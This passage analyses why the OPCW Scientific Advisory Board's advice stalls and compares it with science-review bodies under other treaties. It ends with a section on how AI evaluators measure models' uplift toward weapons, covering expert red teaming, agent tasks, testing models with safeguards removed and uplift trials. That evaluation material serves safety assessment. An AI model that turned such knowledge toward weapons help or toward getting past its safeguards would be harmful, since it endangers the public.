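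A willing sponsor was just as important for the decisions on weapons. The United States and its partners proposed their schedule change 15 weeks after the Board reported on nerve agents. Switzerland kept working on the aerosol issue for 13 years, found allies and accepted the risk of losing a vote. The Board can strengthen a sponsor's case, but it can't submit a proposal or spend years lobbying ambassadors.

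The three successes suggest that the Board should know who could act on a recommendation before making it. If the Director-General can act, the Board should ask for a specific action by a set date. If only governments can, the Board needs to give them findings clear enough for one of them to turn into a proposal. Three successes can't show how often good advice succeeds, though, and we can learn little from them about the advice that governments ignored.

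## Why does some of the Board's advice stall?

The Board's advice usually stalls when it needs something that only governments can give, such as money, secret data or new duties for their own factories. Governments usually note the advice or send it to consultations, where it can stay for years, rather than reject it outright. Advice that the Director-General can carry out with existing staff stalls less often, though by late 2026 the OPCW was short of money even for its regular work.

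### Factories that use microbes

Under the treaty's Verification Annex, a site must be declared if it "produced by synthesis" more than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals in the previous year, with a lower limit for some types of chemical. The annex doesn't specify whether making a chemical in a tank of yeast or bacteria counts as synthesis.

By 2013 the Board had advised that "synthesis" should include production by living cells. The scientific argument is strong, because Article II defines production as the formation of a chemical through a chemical reaction, and that is how living cells make chemicals. A government that reads "synthesis" more narrowly can declare one plant and leave out another that makes the same product using cells.

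In a 2026 dispute that raised a similar question about weapons, five European governments concluded that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a toxin first found in a frog. Arias, then Director-General, recounted in OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that he had told them the toxin's origin didn't affect whether it counted as a chemical weapon. But the duty to declare a factory depends on different words in the treaty, so his answer doesn't settle what "synthesis" means.

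Advice about declarations normally goes to the industry cluster. More than a decade after the Board gave its view, governments had not adopted it. According to OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026), Morocco's ambassador reported in March on informal talks about the chemical industry, but the Council's agenda had no item on biological production. By 2023, the Board had also scaled back its request to further study.

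The burden of declaring and inspecting more sites probably explains much of the delay. A single plant that ferments crops into fuel alcohol can make far more than 200 tonnes a year, so the Board's reading could oblige some countries to declare many sites that pose little danger. The OPCW would then have more sites to choose from but no more inspectors. It carried out 200 industry inspections in 2025, 130 of them at plants in the broad category that includes makers of unlisted organic chemicals. Arias warned that it might not manage the 210 planned for 2026 because of insecurity, travel costs and restrictions in some countries.

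The Board answered a question about chemistry, but governments also had to decide which plants were worth inspecting. A fuel-alcohol plant would be a poor place to make a nerve agent, regardless of how chemists classify its process. The Board might make more progress by describing which biological plants inspectors need to see and which governments could safely exempt.

### Data on the nerve agents listed in 2019

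The nerve agents that members added to Schedule 1 in 2019 have no known commercial use, so sharing data on them would not harm industry. Even so, the Board asked for an exchange of information in 2023 and had to repeat the request in 2024 and 2025.

The most useful data come from experiments with the real chemicals, which few laboratories can lawfully run. The treaty lets members make small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals for research, medicine and protection against attack. Some of this work is done at defence sites, such as an Australian facility in Melbourne that the OPCW inspects. The Board therefore depends largely on defence ministries to meet its request.

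These ministries have good reasons not to share their results. Tests of how well a mask or an antidote works against a nerve agent also show where it fails, which would be useful to an enemy. Some results could help someone who wanted to use the chemical. Sharing detailed measurements would also reveal that a government's scientists had handled the agent. That can be legal, but a rival could present it as a sign of a weapons programme. The Salisbury attack is still disputed, and Russia sent the OPCW another note about it in February 2026.

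Governments may also doubt that the OPCW can keep their data safe. OPCW staff blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails between the Council's October 2025 and March 2026 sessions. According to the OPCW statement, they also stopped an advanced malware campaign of a kind that could give intruders access to confidential information.

This caution makes inspectors' work harder, because they need data on an agent to choose detectors and protective clothing that work against it before a mission, and to decontaminate their equipment afterwards. Laboratories also need the data, because an agent may break down before anyone collects a sample, and chemists then have to identify it from what remains. In August 2025, a sample from a Syrian site tested positive for both a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown products. If an agent is poorly documented, a laboratory might overlook its breakdown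 products or be unable to tell what they came from.

The gap is partial, since laboratories working for the OPCW identified the Salisbury agent in 2018, when no schedule listed it. Countries with advanced defence laboratories can probably manage with their own data. The gap affects the OPCW's inspectors and countries without such laboratories more.

The Board could make its request easier to grant by asking for specific data, such as how to recognise an agent's breakdown products, rather than an "exchange of information". That phrase might mean anything from a reading list to classified test results, and an official who isn't sure which will probably refuse. The OPCW could then pass the specific data to designated laboratories without publishing it.

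### Two Review Conferences without a final document

The last two Review Conferences, in November 2018 and May 2023, ended without an agreed final document. The effect was still visible in March 2026, when the Council recalled earlier reviews of Japan's work to destroy the chemical weapons it had abandoned in China. The OPCW record cites the conference's report for 2013, but for 2018 it mentions only that a review took place, and for 2023 only a "constructive discussion".

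Richard Guthrie reported daily on the 2023 meeting in CBW Events' *The Fifth CWC Review Conference* (2023). It was the shortest Review Conference so far, as governments had allowed only five working days. The Board's chair presented its 45 recommendations on the Wednesday morning. By then the conference's chair had appointed four ambassadors for the difficult subjects, but none for science. The four covered the running of the organisation, industry inspections, the use of chemical weapons, and which campaign groups could attend.

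Delegates made progress on several of these subjects, including industry inspections and staffing. They could not agree on what to write about Syria, which most members believed had used chemical weapons and had not fully declared its programme. On Thursday the chair of the main committee reported a "fundamental divergence of views", and the talks stopped a day early. On Friday the conference adopted a factual report recording that there was no consensus on a final document.

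The Board's recommendations therefore got no collective endorsement, for reasons that had little to do with their merits. Delegations adopt a final document as a package, so a government that objected to a paragraph on Syria could in effect block one on 3D printing. Before the conference, Guthrie had expected some delegations to insist that nothing was agreed until everything was.

Some members considered putting the final document to a vote. Many said afterwards that a large majority had wanted an agreement, so a vote might have succeeded. But Review Conferences had always decided substantive matters by consensus, and other members thought abandoning this practice would be politically damaging.

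The failure did not cancel the Board's report. Arias had already published his formal response, and he could still act on the parts that concerned his staff. He set up the working groups on chemical forensics and AI without instructions from a Review Conference. The loss was greater for advice that required governments to act. In an agreed document, they could have directed the industry cluster to settle the meaning of "synthesis", or committed members to sharing data on the newest Schedule 1 chemicals. Guthrie thought that governments could still turn the points they had nearly agreed on into separate decisions. Two years later, in July 2025, the Council's agenda included an item on following up the Review Conferences, according to the OPCW.

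Syria may be less of an obstacle at the next conference. In July 2026 the OPCW restored the voting rights it had taken from the Assad government, Euronews reported in *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). The Council did this by consensus, according to *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026), an article from Syria's state news agency.

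The dispute with Russia could easily become the next obstacle. In March 2026 the five governments that had investigated Navalny's poisoning used a treaty procedure to demand an explanation from Russia. Russia was only an observer at the Council at the time, so it had no vote there. At a Review Conference it has a seat like every other member, and any member can block a final document because, by practice, they adopt it by consensus.

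### How governments received the AI report

The AI working group's advice should have been easier to act on, since most of it was for OPCW staff. The Republic of Korea's *Agenda Item 21* (2025), a statement to the Conference that November, had already praised the Board's attention to AI. When the Council met in March 2026, the group's report was on the OPCW's website, but the Board had not yet formally adopted it and Arias had not endorsed it.

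The Secretariat briefed the Council on the group's work, and 18 delegations spoke, including China, Russia and the United States. The OPCW record shows no decision.

Cyprus's ambassador, speaking for the European Union, called the report's recommendations "key to the effective implementation of the Convention" (Attas, 2026, *Statement of the European Union*). He wanted experts to monitor AI continuously and offered further voluntary funding for work on emerging technologies.

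India was more guarded. It took note of the recommendations and asked for consultations among members on how to implement them, covering cost, data security, and the effects on the Secretariat's structure and priorities. It also said that any use of AI had to preserve human oversight and the integrity of verification.

These are reasonable questions, especially about the proposed system for reading members' declarations, because it would handle confidential information about their industries. But the group also recommended things that don't need members' agreement, such as a list of companies that sell synthesis-planning software. If governments discuss all 16 recommendations together, the disputed ones could delay the rest.

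India promoted the Trusted AI Commons as a way to help all members use AI, so it was not trying to keep the technology out of the OPCW. The Commons is a voluntary collection of AI resources that several countries had endorsed at a summit India hosted in February. The European Union also wanted every member to take part in the process. The main difference was that the European Union offered money, while India wanted to know what the work would cost and what it might displace.

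### Which AI recommendations have support

Three areas covered by the recommendations already had some staff or money behind them:

- **Monitoring technology.** In 2025 the OPCW's Centre for Chemistry and Technology introduced an AI-supported platform that searches scientific publications, patents and news. Its main purpose is to find equipment worth testing, so it covers only part of what the group wanted.
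- **Training.** Staff were continuing to add virtual reality to inspectors' training.
- **Research.** The OPCW AI Research Challenge offered four teams up to €65,000 each, paid for by the European Union and the United Kingdom, as the OPCW report of May 2024 explains. The European Union was still waiting for the final report in March 2026.

All three began before the group published its report, so they are weak evidence that its advice changed anything, though they show that the advice matched what the Secretariat and its donors already wanted. In his March statement, Arias gave no budget, staffing or date for the software list, the system for reading declarations or the secure chatbot for staff. His 2025 plan to pay for AI expertise from existing resources could help with any of these, but it depended on the OPCW having those resources.

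By November the OPCW was short of money. Dallafior, the new Director-General, told members that it was in a "precarious situation", with a quarter of its €83 million budget missing. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported that the main cause was unpaid contributions from the United States, which had helped fund the AI working group a year earlier. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, had warned in October that the United States had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

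Dallafior told staff that operational work would pause in December. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported in *禁止化學武器組織總幹事：財務陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暫停部分工作* (2026) that she wanted to use the pause to reassess the plans for 2027. The shortfall was about €20 million, more than 75 times the prize fund of the AI Research Challenge. Even the destruction of banned munitions in Syria was at risk, so a chatbot for staff is unlikely to be funded first.

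Voluntary funding from the European Union is now the most plausible way to start the AI work. It would suit a pilot project with an end date, such as a trial of the system for reading declarations, but it is a poor way to pay for permanent specialists because a donor can stop paying at any time. Even specialists on the regular budget would normally have to leave after seven years under OPCW rules. CBW Events noted that this limit had made it harder to keep certain skills.

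### What gets in the way most often

The need for consensus only partly explains why advice stalls, because members can vote instead. They did so in 2021 to stop police from spraying drugs that act on the brain. They vote when a subject matters enough to some of them, and yeast is unlikely to matter that much to many governments. A proposal that waits years for consensus may have no government that cares much about it.

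Rivalry between governments did the most visible damage in 2023, but it doesn't always prevent agreement. States agreed to change the schedules in 2019, and Russia had something to gain from those changes. A hostile government has nothing to bargain for in most of the Board's advice.

Until recently, cost was more often a reason to delay the Board's advice than to refuse it. After a violent group broke into the OPCW's headquarters in December 2021, the organisation found €6 million for the remaining security improvements, mainly from budget surpluses, but still didn't expect construction to start until the end of 2026. In 2025 late payments forced it to take €3 million from its reserves. The shortfall in 2026 is much larger and is probably now the biggest obstacle to the AI recommendations.

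Vague advice is the one cause that the Board can remove by itself. The AI working group's report, for example, had no answer to India's question about money. If it had included even rough cost estimates, the European Union could have offered to pay for a particular project in March, and India could have said which projects worried it. Better drafting would help less in getting data on nerve agents, because governments have reasons to stay silent however clearly the Board asks.

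Counting Council decisions understates the Board's influence, because much of its advice takes effect through the Secretariat without a vote by governments. The working groups on forensics and AI are examples. Drones may be another. The Board heard a briefing on agricultural spraying drones in May 2024, and by March 2026 the Secretariat was preparing a workshop on how drones could help inspectors and how attackers might misuse them.

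However, this kind of influence is hard to verify. The Secretariat may follow the Board's advice because the Board persuaded it, or because it already planned to do the same. Arias, for instance, had his own interest in drones. The Secretariat also can't change what members must declare or force them to hand over data, and it can do little when its operations are on hold.

The OPCW keeps better track of advice from its External Auditor, who checks its accounts and management, than of advice from the Board. The Council's agenda for March 2026 included an item on the status of the auditor's recommendations, but none on the status of the Board's. The Secretariat also gave members a report on how far it had carried out the auditor's recommendations. A similar report for the Board could list who is responsible for each recommendation, what it would cost and what has happened since. The report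 would cost little to produce, and the Director-General could order one without asking governments to vote.

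## How do other treaties review science?

Governments can leave the Board's advice unanswered, but some other treaties tie scientific advice to a decision that governments must make. The Stockholm Convention on long-lasting pollutants, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the UN drug conventions each do this differently. Unlike the OPCW, the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing scientific body, though its members have spent nearly four years negotiating one.

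### Biological weapons: no board yet

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, it has a general purpose criterion, so it covers organisms and toxins that nobody has yet discovered. But it has no inspectors and no organisation like the OPCW, only a small UN office called the Implementation Support Unit. On 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded members that they had no permanent body to assess new science (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

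The Biological Weapons Convention requires its five-yearly Review Conferences to take new scientific developments into account, and governments later added annual meetings of experts. *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli, 2021) lists complaints about those meetings from the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of national science academies. The network complained that governments fixed the topics five years ahead, non-specialists contributed too much, and specific questions from governments went unanswered. The meetings also depended on each Review Conference agreeing a work programme. The 2016 conference failed to agree one and left the decision to the following year's annual meeting.

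Hardly anyone opposes a better system in principle. Argentina was among its supporters at the first Review Conference in 1980. When Revill and colleagues surveyed all 183 members, 39 of the 42 that replied wanted a systematic review of science. The survey is weak evidence about the other 141, because governments that care about scientific advice were probably more likely to reply.

### Open or limited membership

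The survey also found that governments disagreed mainly over the body's membership. Of those that replied, 23 wanted limited membership and 12 wanted some form of open membership.

A small committee can discuss a subject in depth, and whoever appoints it can choose members with the right mix of skills. But most countries would have no expert on the committee, and those with little biotechnology of their own might suspect that richer countries were writing the advice. A body open to nominees from any government avoids this problem, but a meeting of well over a hundred nominees may start to resemble the diplomatic meetings it is supposed to inform.

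Negotiators chose to have both. In December 2022 the ninth Review Conference set up a Working Group to strengthen the treaty and told it to recommend a way of reviewing science. By August 2025, CBW Events noted, far fewer governments were stating a preference for either model. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which its chair circulated that October, describes a hybrid in three parts:

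- **A Review Group**, to which every member may send one expert. It would meet for four days a year and write a broad review.
- **A Reporting Committee** of up to 25 experts, which would take that review, meet twice for three days and write a report with findings and recommendations.
- **Temporary working groups** of up to 15 people, including outsiders, to study single subjects.

Much of this comes from the OPCW. The committee would be the same size as the Board, its members would serve as individuals, and the draft's wording on including people from universities, industry and defence organisations is almost the same as in the Board's rules. The committee would be better funded, however. Member states' regular dues would pay for ten days of meetings a year, the committee members' costs and three new staff, whereas the OPCW guarantees the Board travel money for only one meeting.

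The biggest difference comes from having no Director-General. At the OPCW, one person can appoint the experts, ask them a question and set up a working group. Under the October draft, the Review Conference, which decides by consensus, would choose the committee. A temporary working group would go ahead only if no member objected (a "silence procedure"), so any government could stop one. The Board answered the Director-General's questions about nerve agents nine weeks after the Salisbury request. Under the draft, governments that asked a question in December would normally get an answer the following December.

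Setting up the mechanism is awkward too. CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026) describes a plan in which the mechanism's chair would prepare a list of committee members for the Review Conference to approve. But only the Review Conference can create the mechanism, so there would not yet be a chair to prepare the list. Delegates also disagreed about who should replace an expert who leaves. If the expert's government picks the successor, the seat would look as if it belongs to that government.

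### The Trieste trial run

Scientists tested the hybrid model, with AI as the subject, before governments had agreed to it. The InterAcademy Partnership ran the exercise with the US National Academies and describes it in *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention*. An online meeting on 14 November 2023 stood in for the open group, and its participants tried to narrow the questions. On 27 and 28 February 2024, 38 participants from 32 countries met in Trieste, Italy, as the smaller committee.

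After three briefings, the participants discussed in two groups how AI could help or harm international cooperation and security. They pointed out that turning an AI's digital design into a biological weapon still takes a laboratory, equipment and skilled people. They considered AI protein-design tools the most immediately relevant to the treaty, because people could misuse them to design toxins. They also doubted that laboratory robots remove the need for skill, since somebody has to program and repair them. The OPCW's working group on AI gave that point much less weight two years later.

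The participants wanted someone to review AI continuously, and suggested a primer for diplomats on AI and a temporary working group on protein design. The organisers had not asked for formal recommendations, and the participants made none.

The organisers judged the trial a success, and it showed that scientists from many countries could discuss a sensitive subject and accept a common report within two days. But it was an easy version of the task, because the organisers invited the participants, discussion was off the record, and no government had to approve the experts or the text. Negotiators in Geneva have found those issues hardest.

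The trial also gives some reason to doubt the two-stage design. The smaller meeting was supposed to build on the larger one, but by the InterAcademy Partnership's own account, the smaller meeting's group discussions raised many of the same issues. That meeting produced a long list of possible benefits and dangers, and suggested that a temporary working group might set priorities. "AI and biosecurity" may have been too broad a question for any committee to settle in two days.

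Parts of the report went out of date quickly. Participants in Trieste listed as one of AI's limitations that protein design tools could not design anything as complicated as a virus. Thirty months later, the Working Group's chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, opened a session by mentioning recent reports that AI had designed viruses not seen in nature. A body that reported every five years could have left governments relying on the old assessment until 2029.

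### Who receives the advice

The United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, an automatic transcript, shows that delegates spent much of the afternoon of 18 August 2026 debating how often the scientists should report, and to whom. Russia wanted the committee's reports to go to the Review Conference, because the treaty gives it the job of considering new science. Britain replied that holding five annual reports for one meeting would seriously undermine their value. The United States proposed annual reports to the yearly meeting of members. France and Germany supported this, and Panama and Singapore also wanted governments to hear from the scientists every year. Cuba would not accept sending the reports to the yearly meeting. Iran wanted the small committee to submit its work to the open group, which would then advise the Review Conference.

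The argument is partly about which meeting can act on a report. Russia and some other countries want to keep the yearly meeting's powers small, and that meeting may start to take decisions on a report if it receives one. But if only the Review Conference receives the report, governments can ignore a warning for up to five years without breaking any rule.

A small group guided by Pakistan found a compromise the next day, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The open Review Group will report to members every year, and the Review Conference will get a five-year compilation. Britain and its allies got their annual report. Iran also gained, because the smaller committee's findings will reach governments through a body in which every government has its own nominee. That could weaken the findings, depending on how freely the nominees speak.

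Delegates also argued about conflicts of interest. Canada said that scientists routinely declare their interests. Russia replied that it had no such practice, and worried that governments could use groundless accusations to block an expert's work. Meyer repeatedly asked what would happen to someone who lied. The October 2025 draft had allowed the mechanism's leaders to suspend or dismiss a member for misconduct, but Germany said that negotiators had since removed language on consequences. France suggested that experts submit their declarations before being appointed, which would at least let governments review them in time.

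### Where the negotiations stood in December 2026

The Working Group began its tenth and last planned session on 7 December, with five days to finish. According to CBW Events, delegates had agreed on about half of the draft report by December 2025. That share rose to about 70 per cent in February 2026 and 93.5 per cent in August, counting passages that delegates had accepted only informally.

The talks may be further from success than these percentages suggest. Agreement on each paragraph is provisional until members accept the whole report, and the remaining text includes the hardest questions. Delegates had not settled what the yearly meeting may decide or how far the new bodies must work by consensus. *The BWC Working Group* (Guthrie, 2026) reports that some delegates ask for consensus reports from the scientists, though many of them would accept a report that sets out differing views.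 Scientists use "consensus" to mean broad agreement, while diplomats use it to mean that nobody objects. If a committee strictly followed the diplomats' meaning, one member could remove an unwelcome finding.

Progress on the science body also depends on disputes unrelated to science. Negotiators have paired it with a second mechanism to help countries with peaceful biology, and the two texts mirror each other. The second mechanism brings in old disputes over export controls and sanctions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) found members still far apart on these issues after August. Russia repeatedly refused to confirm one paragraph on the science body until other delegations accepted a different paragraph. Only the United States opposed references to gender balance and fair regional representation.

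Even if the report is completed, the tenth Review Conference would still have to decide on it in 2027. Meyer has suggested wording the report so that the conference can start the new bodies immediately. Otherwise members might have to wait for the next one, in 2032. If the talks fail, CBW Events expects many governments to be unwilling to pay for another four years of them.

### The Stockholm Convention: written criteria and fixed stages

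The Stockholm Convention, in force since 2004, restricts persistent organic pollutants, which are chemicals that last for years, build up in living things and travel far from where people release them. Its review committee has 31 members, with seats for each region. Governments nominate experts in assessing or managing chemicals, and the Conference of the Parties appoints them.

A review starts when any member proposes a chemical. The committee then works through three stages, which the treaty sets out in Article 8 and its annexes:

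1. **Screening.** The committee compares the chemical with written criteria for persistence, accumulation, long-range travel and harm. Some are numerical. A chemical counts as persistent, for example, if half of it remains in water after two months or in soil after six.
2. **Risk profile.** The committee decides whether the chemical's spread is likely to cause enough harm "that global action is warranted".
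3. **Risk management.** It looks at costs, substitutes and possible exemptions, and recommends whether to list the chemical.

The committee can pass a recommendation by a two-thirds vote if it can't reach consensus. Under the treaty, a lack of full scientific certainty must not stop a proposal from moving forward. The Conference of the Parties, which meets every two years, must then decide whether to list the chemical. If it can't reach consensus, three-quarters of the members voting can adopt the listing, though a member may opt out.

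In 2015, the European Union proposed listing PFOA, a chemical used to make non-stick and stain-resistant products. The committee found that it met the screening criteria that October, adopted the risk profile in September 2016 and completed its advice in 2018. The Conference listed PFOA in May 2019, about four years after the proposal. PFOA does not accumulate in fish enough to meet the numerical test, but it builds up in people and other mammals. The criteria worked well here because they allowed the committee to consider this evidence while requiring it to explain its reasoning. Large American manufacturers had already agreed to stop using PFOA by 2015, which must have made the listing easier.

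Although the stages of review are fixed, a chemical can stay in one almost indefinitely when the criteria leave room for doubt. Short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals used in metalworking fluids and plastics, passed screening in 2006, but the committee did not adopt a risk profile until 2015. Members disagreed about whether the small amounts found in remote places were likely to do significant harm. The Conference listed the chemicals in 2017, eleven years after the proposal.

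### The Montreal Protocol: reports on a timetable

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Article 6 requires members to reassess these controls at least every four years, even if nobody has raised a concern, using reports from expert panels. There are now three panels, covering the science of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and technology and economics. The technology and economics panel also reports every year. Governments nominate many of the experts and set the panels' questions.

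The panels estimate how the ozone layer will respond to different controls and whether industry has workable substitutes, without applying a pass-or-fail test. Governments can then see what a faster phase-out would achieve and whether companies could manage it.

Members can also act on the answer quickly. For a chemical the treaty already controls, they can "adjust" the timetable by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds vote with majorities among both developed and developing countries. The new timetable binds every member without ratification, usually six months after formal notice. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

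The 1987 Montreal Protocol required only a halving of CFCs, the main ozone-depleting chemicals, by the end of the century. Its assessment panels first reported in 1989, and in June 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000. The next scientific assessment, at the end of 1991, found ozone loss over heavily populated parts of the world as well as the poles. In November 1992, governments moved the deadline for developed countries up to 1996.

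The panels deserve only part of the credit, because moving faster had become fairly cheap by the time they told governments it was possible. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and some expected to profit from selling the substitutes. From 1990, a special fund paid developing countries' extra costs.

The system later missed a serious breach. Production of CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, should have ended worldwide by 2010, and governments' official figures showed that it had. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012. A year later, another team traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Scientists working outside the four-year cycle had found the problem from air measurements, about five years after it began.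 The quality of a regular report depends on the monitoring behind it, and few stations were close enough to likely sources.

### The drug conventions: a recommendation and a vote

Two UN treaties, from 1961 and 1971, list the drugs that countries must control. A review can start when a member state or the World Health Organization (WHO) notifies the UN about a substance. WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence then assesses how likely people are to abuse the substance or become dependent on it, how much harm it does, and whether it is useful as a medicine. The WHO Director-General appoints the committee's members as individuals.

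WHO sends its recommendation to the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, where 53 elected governments vote on it. A simple majority is enough under the 1961 treaty, while the 1971 treaty requires two-thirds of all the Commission's members. The 1971 treaty also divides the work unusually clearly, making WHO's findings "determinative as to medical and scientific matters" and letting governments weigh economic, social, legal and other factors. A government can therefore reject the recommendation without disputing the science.

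The process can be fast. WHO's committee reviewed isotonitazene, a synthetic opioid, in October 2020, and the Commission added it to Schedule I of the 1961 treaty the following April.

The decision on cannabis took longer. The committee completed its review in November 2018, and in January 2019 WHO recommended several changes, including removing cannabis from the 1961 treaty's list of especially dangerous drugs with little medical value. The Commission postponed the vote in March 2019 and again in March 2020. On 2 December 2020 it approved the removal by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention, and adopted none of the other changes. The vote produced a clear answer and a public record of who supported it, but governments were able to delay it for almost two years.

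Governments placed cannabis on that list in 1961, but WHO's committee did not fully review the decision until 2018. Reviews start only when somebody asks for one, and for 57 years nobody who could request one pushed hard enough. The Montreal timetable avoids this failure. The drug treaties also list substances mostly one at a time, so illegal producers can switch to a slightly different molecule. Governments have reported more than a thousand new drugs of this kind to the UN, far more than the Commission has listed. The chemical weapons schedules have the same weakness.

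### The five arrangements compared

The row for the Biological Weapons Convention describes the draft, since nothing is in force.

| Treaty | Who appoints the experts | What starts a review | Criteria | Speed | Must anyone respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention (the Board) | The Director-General, from governments' nominees | A yearly session or the Director-General's request | None fixed | Nine weeks for an urgent question, about a year for a study of AI | The Director-General replies, but governments need not act |
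| Biological Weapons Convention (draft) | Each government for the open group, the Review Conference for the committee | Themes from the Review Conference and topics from members | None fixed | One report a year | Not settled |
| Stockholm Convention | The Conference of the Parties, from governments' nominees | A member's proposal | Written, partly numerical | About four years for PFOA, eleven for chlorinated paraffins | Yes, the Conference must decide |
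| Montreal Protocol | Members of the treaty and the panels' own leaders | The calendar, at least every four years | Questions from governments | Eleven months from the 1991 assessment to new limits | Yes, members must reassess the controls |
| UN drug conventions | The WHO Director-General | A notice from a member or WHO | Written, with room for judgement | Six months for isotonitazene, two years for cannabis | The Commission votes, without a deadline |

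Under the three treaties in the lower rows, scientists advise a body that has a specific decision to make and can make it by vote. Governments have to support, oppose or openly postpone proposals such as "list this chemical" or "end production four years earlier." The Board, by contrast, mostly recommends that somebody monitor or consider something or hold a workshop, and governments can note these recommendations without taking a position.

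Written criteria seem to help for a similar reason. Scientists know when they have finished, and governments find it harder to reject a finding merely because it is inconvenient. But criteria don't guarantee speed, as the case of chlorinated paraffins shows, and the Montreal panels have done well without them. Criteria also suit some subjects better than others. A laboratory can measure how long a chemical lasts in water, but there is no agreed way to measure how much a new technology adds to the risk of an attack.

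How experts are chosen appears to matter less than what governments must do with their advice. Governments nominate the experts on both the Board and the Stockholm committee, but only the Stockholm committee's advice automatically leads to a decision. If that pattern holds more widely, the negotiators in Geneva have spent a great deal of time on membership and still have to settle the more important question of how governments must respond to a report.

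Five cases can't establish any of this, especially when they were chosen because their designs differ. The treaties that most readily act on advice cover pollution and drugs, while the two that struggle cover weapons, where governments keep secrets and suspect one another of cheating. Either the design or the subject could explain the difference, and these cases can't show which, because no weapons treaty here uses the Stockholm or Montreal design. The worked examples are also mostly famous ones, and nobody has counted how often each body's ordinary advice leads to no action.

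Comparing two cases under the Chemical Weapons Convention avoids part of this problem, because the treaty and its members stay the same. When governments proposed new entries for the schedules in 2018, the procedure set deadlines for the Director-General and the Council, and the Conference decided within fourteen months. The Board's advice on biological production had no such procedure and had still not led to a decision after a decade. But the 2018 proposals concerned nerve agents and followed an attack in England, so the deadlines may only partly explain the faster decision.

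## How do AI evaluators measure help towards weapons today?

AI evaluators have good evidence that models can provide a lot of knowledge about dangerous biology and help people plan laboratory work. Evaluators know much less about whether that help enables an untrained person to carry out the work, and very little of the published evidence concerns chemical weapons. They can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they test separate parts of the job, or harmless work that needs similar skills.

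AI evaluators use five main kinds of test: question sets, probing by experts, tasks for AI agents, comparisons of people working with and without a model, and laboratory trials with novices. Tests later in this list tend to be slower and more expensive, but they also come closer to measuring what evaluators want to know.

### Questions, experts and agents

Evaluators can give a model and human specialists the same set of questions and compare their scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virus laboratories, human experts average about 22 per cent. In September 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 58 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1 in the model's system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model.

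The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives similar results for chemistry and biology together. Models first matched the institute's experts on open-ended questions in 2024, and by late 2025 they outperformed the experts by up to 60 per cent. They were also up to 90 per cent better than experts at helping someone troubleshoot an experiment. Both figures are the best results, so typical ones were lower.

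A high score shows that a model can answer a specialist's clear question, but a beginner may not know what to ask, or may not notice when the answer is wrong. Questions also leak online. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that a few of their participants found questions from two public sets posted in full, so a model could have been trained on them.

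In expert probing, often called red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and then rate what they got. Anthropic's experts rate uplift from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, to 4, for insights that only a world-leading expert could offer. They also rate whether the resulting plan could work, on a scale from 0 to 3. The biologists who probed Mythos 5.1 gave it a median uplift score of 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields.

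Probing can follow a project from beginning to end, including the decisions between steps, but it relies on the judgement of a few people who already know the subject. Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while other users carried them forward. An expert may therefore call a plan useful after fixing faults that would have stopped a beginner. An expert may also underrate the model's help by dismissing as obvious an explanation that a beginner needed.

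In agent tasks, a model works alone with software tools, sometimes for many hours. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 out of 1 on two long planning tasks in virology, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. It also roughly matched the best of 57 skilled people on a task that involved designing RNA, a molecule related to DNA. Such tasks show what a model can do without a capable user, which matters more as agents improve. The result is still a computer file, which can be difficult to grade. Anthropic warned that automatic scoring on one of its tests could pass a design that wouldn't work and fail one that might.

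Evaluators often test a version of the model without safeguards, because they learn little about the model's knowledge when it refuses to answer. The results therefore estimate how dangerous the model would be if its safeguards failed.

### How to calculate uplift

To measure uplift, evaluators have two similar groups of people attempt the same task, one with the model and one without it. They divide the first group's success rate by the second's to get a ratio, and subtract the second rate from the first to get the difference in percentage points. The trials in this table are invented.

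| Invented trial | Success with the model | Success without it | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small groups | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 3 | 20 points |
| Large groups, comparison group has only a textbook | 60 of 200 | 20 of 200 | 3 | 20 points |
| Large groups, comparison group has the whole internet | 60 of 200 | 50 of 200 | 1.2 | 5 points |

Luck could explain why success tripled with the model in the small trial. If the model made no difference and everyone had a 20 per cent chance of succeeding, the group with the model would still finish at least two successes ahead about one time in five.

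Luck matters much less in the large trials, where the model is equally useful in both comparisons and only the comparison group differs. The model seems to help a lot when compared with a textbook alone, because people with only a textbook do badly, but people with search engines and videos do nearly as well as those using the model. The comparison with internet users is fairer because almost anyone planning an attack would have the internet. However, a trial will understate uplift if people in the comparison group secretly use a chatbot, or just read the AI summary above their search results.

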